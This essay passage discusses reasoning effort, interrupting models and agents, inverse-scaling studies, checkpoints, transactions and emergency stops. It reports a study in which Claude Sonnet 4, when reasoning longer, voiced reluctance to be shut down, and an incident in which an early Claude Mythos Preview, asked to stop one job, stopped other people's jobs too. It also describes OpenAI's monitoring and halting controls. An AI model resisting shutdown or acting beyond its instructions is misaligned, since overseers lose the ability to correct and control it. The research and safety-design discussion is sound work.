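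Claude models also make fewer tool calls at lower effort levels, and in long agent prompts Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check at "low". A skipped check may have no effect on most tasks. But if an agent deletes old backups without checking that the new ones work, nobody will notice a faulty backup until someone needs it.

### Asking for an answer midway

Some products let the user interrupt the model. Bhatia's *Gemini is rolling out a new button* describes an "Answer now" button that appears while Gemini is reasoning and gets a quicker answer from the selected model. It replaced a "Skip" button, which was closer to a fallback than to an interruption because it switched to a faster model.

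Other controls let users redirect the model while it works. TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* describes an "Update" button for adding information during a slow answer, and OpenAI told users of the later GPT-5.5 that they could add instructions while the model was thinking. Wu and colleagues tested similar updates on open models, which often rejected the new information. Being able to send a correction therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will use it well.

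According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 may begin a response while it is still thinking and add more detail later. The early part therefore has to make sense on its own. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the answer starts with "Usually, yes", then adds a minute later that people with kidney disease should avoid the combination. A reader with kidney disease who leaves after the first line has a well-formed answer that is true for most people but dangerous for that reader.

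### Tasks on which longer reasoning does worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer. They call this inverse scaling. They varied the length of the reasoning in two ways:

- In the controlled setup, the prompt asked for a certain amount of reasoning, using phrases such as "think harder" and a token budget, or the built-in effort levels of OpenAI's models.
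- In the natural setup, the prompt didn't mention a budget. The researchers sampled five responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and calculated the accuracy at each rank.

The simplest task was counting. A prompt might state that you have an apple and an orange, add up to five irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of Python code, and then ask how many fruits you have. The answer was always 2. These are some of the largest falls:

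| Distraction | Model and setup | Shortest reasoning | Longest reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability statements | Claude Opus 4, both setups | Nearly 100% | About 85% to 90% |
| Five probability statements | DeepSeek R1, natural | 70% | 30% |
| Python code | Claude Opus 4, controlled | Nearly 100% | About 80% |

OpenAI's o3 was more resistant to these distractions, and in the controlled setup it did better on the Python version when it reasoned more. But it struggled with questions worded like well-known puzzles. One question gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the birthday puzzle and tried to apply its complicated solution. Adding irrelevant statements raised o3's accuracy, probably because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

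Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. The problem largely disappeared when the prompt included a few example students with their grades.

The last task used 200 logic puzzles, in which the model must deduce facts such as who lives in which position from a set of clues. In the natural setup, accuracy fell as responses got longer for all three models that Gema and colleagues discuss in detail. In their shortest responses, the models tended to work through the clues in order, while in their longest they tried one arrangement after another and questioned earlier deductions. Results in the controlled setup were more mixed, and Opus 4's accuracy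 rose, fell, then rose again as its reasoning got longer.

The natural results need careful interpretation because nobody assigned the response lengths. A model that is failing to solve a problem may reason for longer, so its longest responses would be the least accurate even if the extra reasoning did no harm. In that case, cutting a response short would just give a wrong answer sooner. The controlled setup is better evidence that asking for more reasoning can lower accuracy, but it tests a budget set beforehand, so it doesn't show what happens when a user interrupts.

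Gema and colleagues built these tasks to find failures, so their results show that a larger budget can hurt performance, but not how often it does in ordinary use. On standard arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant information in the questions, accuracy stayed high as the reasoning grew longer. The models they tested are now old, but Anthropic also warns that the "max" level of the newer Claude Opus 4.7 can lead to overthinking on some tasks that need structured output or less intelligence.

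### Whether more reasoning makes a model safer

Gema and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of multiple-choice questions about conduct that matters for safety. One set asks whether the model would object to being switched off. In one question, the developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, which can answer that it is okay with this or that it is not. The table shows how often three models gave the answer that expresses no wish to survive:

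| Model | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 47% |
| OpenAI o3 | 72% | 76% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71% to 72% | 71% to 72% |

Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any feelings about being shut down. With a large reasoning budget, it often described a reluctance to stop but questioned whether that reluctance was real. The short denials may be stock phrases from training, in which case reasoning could be revealing more about the model rather than making it less safe. In either case, these are statements about an imagined shutdown, and they don't show that the model would resist a real one.

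The researchers focused on this set because its trends were clear, while most of the others were flat or noisy. If 15 unrelated sets each had a 5% chance of showing a false trend, there would be a 54% chance that at least one did. A fall of 13 points is stronger evidence than a borderline result, but it comes from one model on one set. On questions about accepting changes to their goals, several models did worse with some reasoning than with none, then stayed about level as the reasoning budget grew.

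However, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* reports that the company's reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently and resist adversarial prompts better. It attributes this to deliberative alignment, a training method that teaches a model to reason about written guidelines before it answers. Gema and colleagues accept that more reasoning generally improves robustness, citing Zaremba and colleagues (2025), among others.

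These findings are compatible because a model trained to consult its guidelines while reasoning can be safer than one that answers at once, and still do worse on some questions when it reasons for very long. But if such a model would have identified a request as dangerous only after 800 tokens of reasoning, a user who forces an answer after 200 may get a reply that the model would otherwise have refused to give. OpenAI compared different kinds of model, so its results don't establish how often this happens.

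A developer therefore needs to measure safe conduct separately at each effort level. Here is a made-up example:

| Effort | Tasks completed correctly | Unsafe actions per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 6 |
| Medium | 88% | 2 |
| High | 91% | 4 |

High effort is the best choice on accuracy alone, but testing safety only at medium effort would underestimate the risk by half. Gema and colleagues recommend testing safety over the full range of reasoning lengths. For a product with an "Answer now" button, the tests should also include answers that users force early.

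### When the partial output is a changed world

If a user stops a chatbot, the worst result is usually a bad answer, which the user can ignore. An agent's partial output also includes the actions it has already taken. For example, if a user stops an agent after it e-mails the wrong meeting time to forty people but before it sends the correction, those people will still have the wrong time.

Once an agent has acted, it can no longer fall back on doing nothing, as Dean and Boddy's robot always can. The state partway through a job can also be worse than both the start and the finish, so the value of stopping may fall before it rises. Cim and colleagues saw this with coding agents, some of which broke a correct program and later repaired it.

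The design of the job matters here. Suppose an agent has an hour to convert 10,000 customer records to a new format, and someone stops it after 40 minutes:

| Method | After 40 minutes | After 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the records in place, with a website that reads only one format | The website fails on some customers | All records converted |
| Convert a copy, then switch the website to it | The old records still work, but nothing has improved | All records converted |
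| Convert one record at a time, with a website that reads both formats | About 6,700 converted, and every record works | All records converted |

All three methods finish at the same time, so checking only the final state would show no difference between them. The second behaves like a one-shot algorithm with a safe fallback. The third is properly interruptible, because every intermediate state is usable and better than the last. It needs more preparation, since someone first has to make the website read both formats.

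A correction from the user causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent has reserved a hotel in Paris when the user changes the destination to Rome. A reasoning model only has to revise its text, but the agent also has to keep track of the reservation and cancel it.

### Checkpoints and transactions

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, and returning to it is called rollback. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a checkpoint before each prompt from the user, and the user can later restore the files, the conversation or both. Anthropic lists several things that this usually can't undo:

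- changes to files made by commands that the agent runs in the shell, such as deleting or moving a file;
- most edits by subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts;
- changes made outside the session, by a person or another session.

The system saves a checkpoint at each user prompt rather than at each of the agent's steps. If an agent works for three hours on one prompt and makes a mistake in the last ten minutes, restoring the checkpoint also removes the good work done before the mistake. Anthropic recommends using checkpoints alongside a version-control system such as Git, which keeps a permanent history of the project.

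A transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. To move €100 between two accounts, a program has to subtract it from one and add it to the other. The database treats both changes as provisional until the program commits them. If the program stops after the subtraction, the database undoes it and both accounts keep their old balances. This guarantee holds for every interruption, however well or badly the agent reasons. It doesn't cover whether the transfer should be made, so a transaction can still send the full amount to the wrong account.

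Neither method reaches beyond the system that implements it:

| Action | What is possible after an interruption |
|---|---|
| Editing a file in the project | Restore a saved copy |
| Changing a database inside a transaction | Cancel everything before the commit |
| Paying a supplier | Ask for a refund, which the supplier may refuse |
| Sending an e-mail | Send a correction, which may come too late |
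| Publishing a password | Change the password, although others may already have used it |

Refunds and corrections are compensating actions, meaning new actions that repair the effects of earlier ones. An agent stopped without warning can't carry them out, so someone else has to.

When an action can't be undone, a designer can have the agent delay it or ask for permission first. The agent can write all forty e-mails as drafts and send them only after checking them, so most interruptions leave only drafts. Anthropic's service for running agents can pause before a tool call until a person allows or denies it, as Anthropic's *Session event stream* describes. Waiting works less well for an agent that has to act in real time, because events continue in the meantime. Approving one step at a time also doesn't ensure that a sequence gets finished. A person may approve deleting the old records and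 then be away when the agent asks to install the new ones.

### What a stop button does

When a developer interrupts one of these agents, any text the model is writing stops at once. If the agent is running a tool, the interruption can take longer, and the session counts as running until it takes effect. The interruption doesn't end any separate workflow runs the agent has started. Afterwards, the session's stop reason is the same as when the agent finishes a turn by itself. A program that reads only this reason could treat a half-converted database as a completed job, so it also has to check the session's history for the interruption.

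A spending limit can also stop an agent partway. Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage* explains that when a session reaches its cap, each thread pauses before its next request to the model. That pause may fall between a deletion and the step that replaces the deleted data. Sending the agent a message doesn't restart it, so a user who wants it to clean up has to raise or remove the cap first. It may therefore be wise to reserve some money for cleanup, much as OpenAI advises reserving tokens for the answer.

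In other products, the stop button only passes on the request. Slack's `agent_session_stopped` event notifies an app that the user has clicked "stop". The app should then end the work, clean up and confirm to the user that it has stopped, but the button would look the same even if the app's developer had implemented this badly.

### Halting a system and getting an answer from it

Sometimes the person who interrupts a model only wants it to stop. If the model is doing something dangerous, the aim is to prevent further actions, and a halt that produces no result, such as cutting the power, can be a complete success. The ability to halt is separate from the ability to give a usable answer early. A chatbot that gives a good early answer, for example, may have left a tool running.

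OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is about halting models. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) summarises its measures for models in research, in use by staff and on public release. OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can also stop the model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. On 9 November, OpenAI's *Safety* news page announced Control Room, a tool to track and stop AI workloads.

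The 35 seconds begin with the instruction, so they don't include the time that people or software need to notice the problem. An agent that issues a command every two seconds could issue 17 more before the limit. The limit also applies only to the model's output. When that output stops, a file transfer may be incomplete, or a command that the model issued earlier may still be running on another machine.

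If a model may be misbehaving, it is reasonable to stop it immediately and clean up afterward, because giving it another five minutes to tidy up would also give it five more minutes to act. Separate software or people should then do the cleanup, as in a Simplex architecture. When a user only wants to change an agent's task, there is less reason to hurry, and letting the agent finish its current transaction may be safer. A system that acts on the world therefore needs at least an emergency stop and a slower one. The emergency stop shouldn't rely on the agent to carry it out. When a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to stop one job, it stopped other people's jobs too.

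### When an average curve is enough

For many uses, a measured curve of average quality is all a user needs. Suppose a company uses a model to answer questions about its manuals. Switching from high to low effort lowers accuracy from 92% to 89% and saves 40 seconds per question. An employee who gets a wrong answer notices and spends five minutes finding the right one. The three extra errors per hundred questions add an average of 9 seconds per question, so low effort saves 31 seconds overall. Some questions get worse answers than before, but the errors are small, visible and easy to correct, so the company would gain little from a proof about every single answer.

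The same calculation is unreliable for an agent that can delete a company's data, because a manager comparing the expected loss with the time saved doesn't know the chance of a disaster. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the manager would need that many for each effort level. The trials would also have to include interruptions at awkward moments, which tests of finished tasks leave out. Better performance on other tasks also wouldn't restore lost data.

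One objection is that people routinely rely on average performance in dangerous work. A hospital can't prove that a tired doctor will make the right decision at four in the morning, and sending patients away until it can would also harm them. If a model does better than the available alternative under the same deadlines, refusing to use it will lead to more deaths. This is a strong argument when no safe fallback exists, but the comparison has to be made under the conditions in which people will interrupt the model.

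Much of the disagreement depends on whether something outside the model limits the damage. Pek and Althoff's BMW stopped in front of the foam car even when its planner chose speeds at random. With such a fallback, the planner's average quality mainly determines how often the car has to brake, and a measured curve is a sensible way to choose between planners. An agent that sends e-mails has no such fallback after it sends a message, so any limit on the damage has to apply beforehand.
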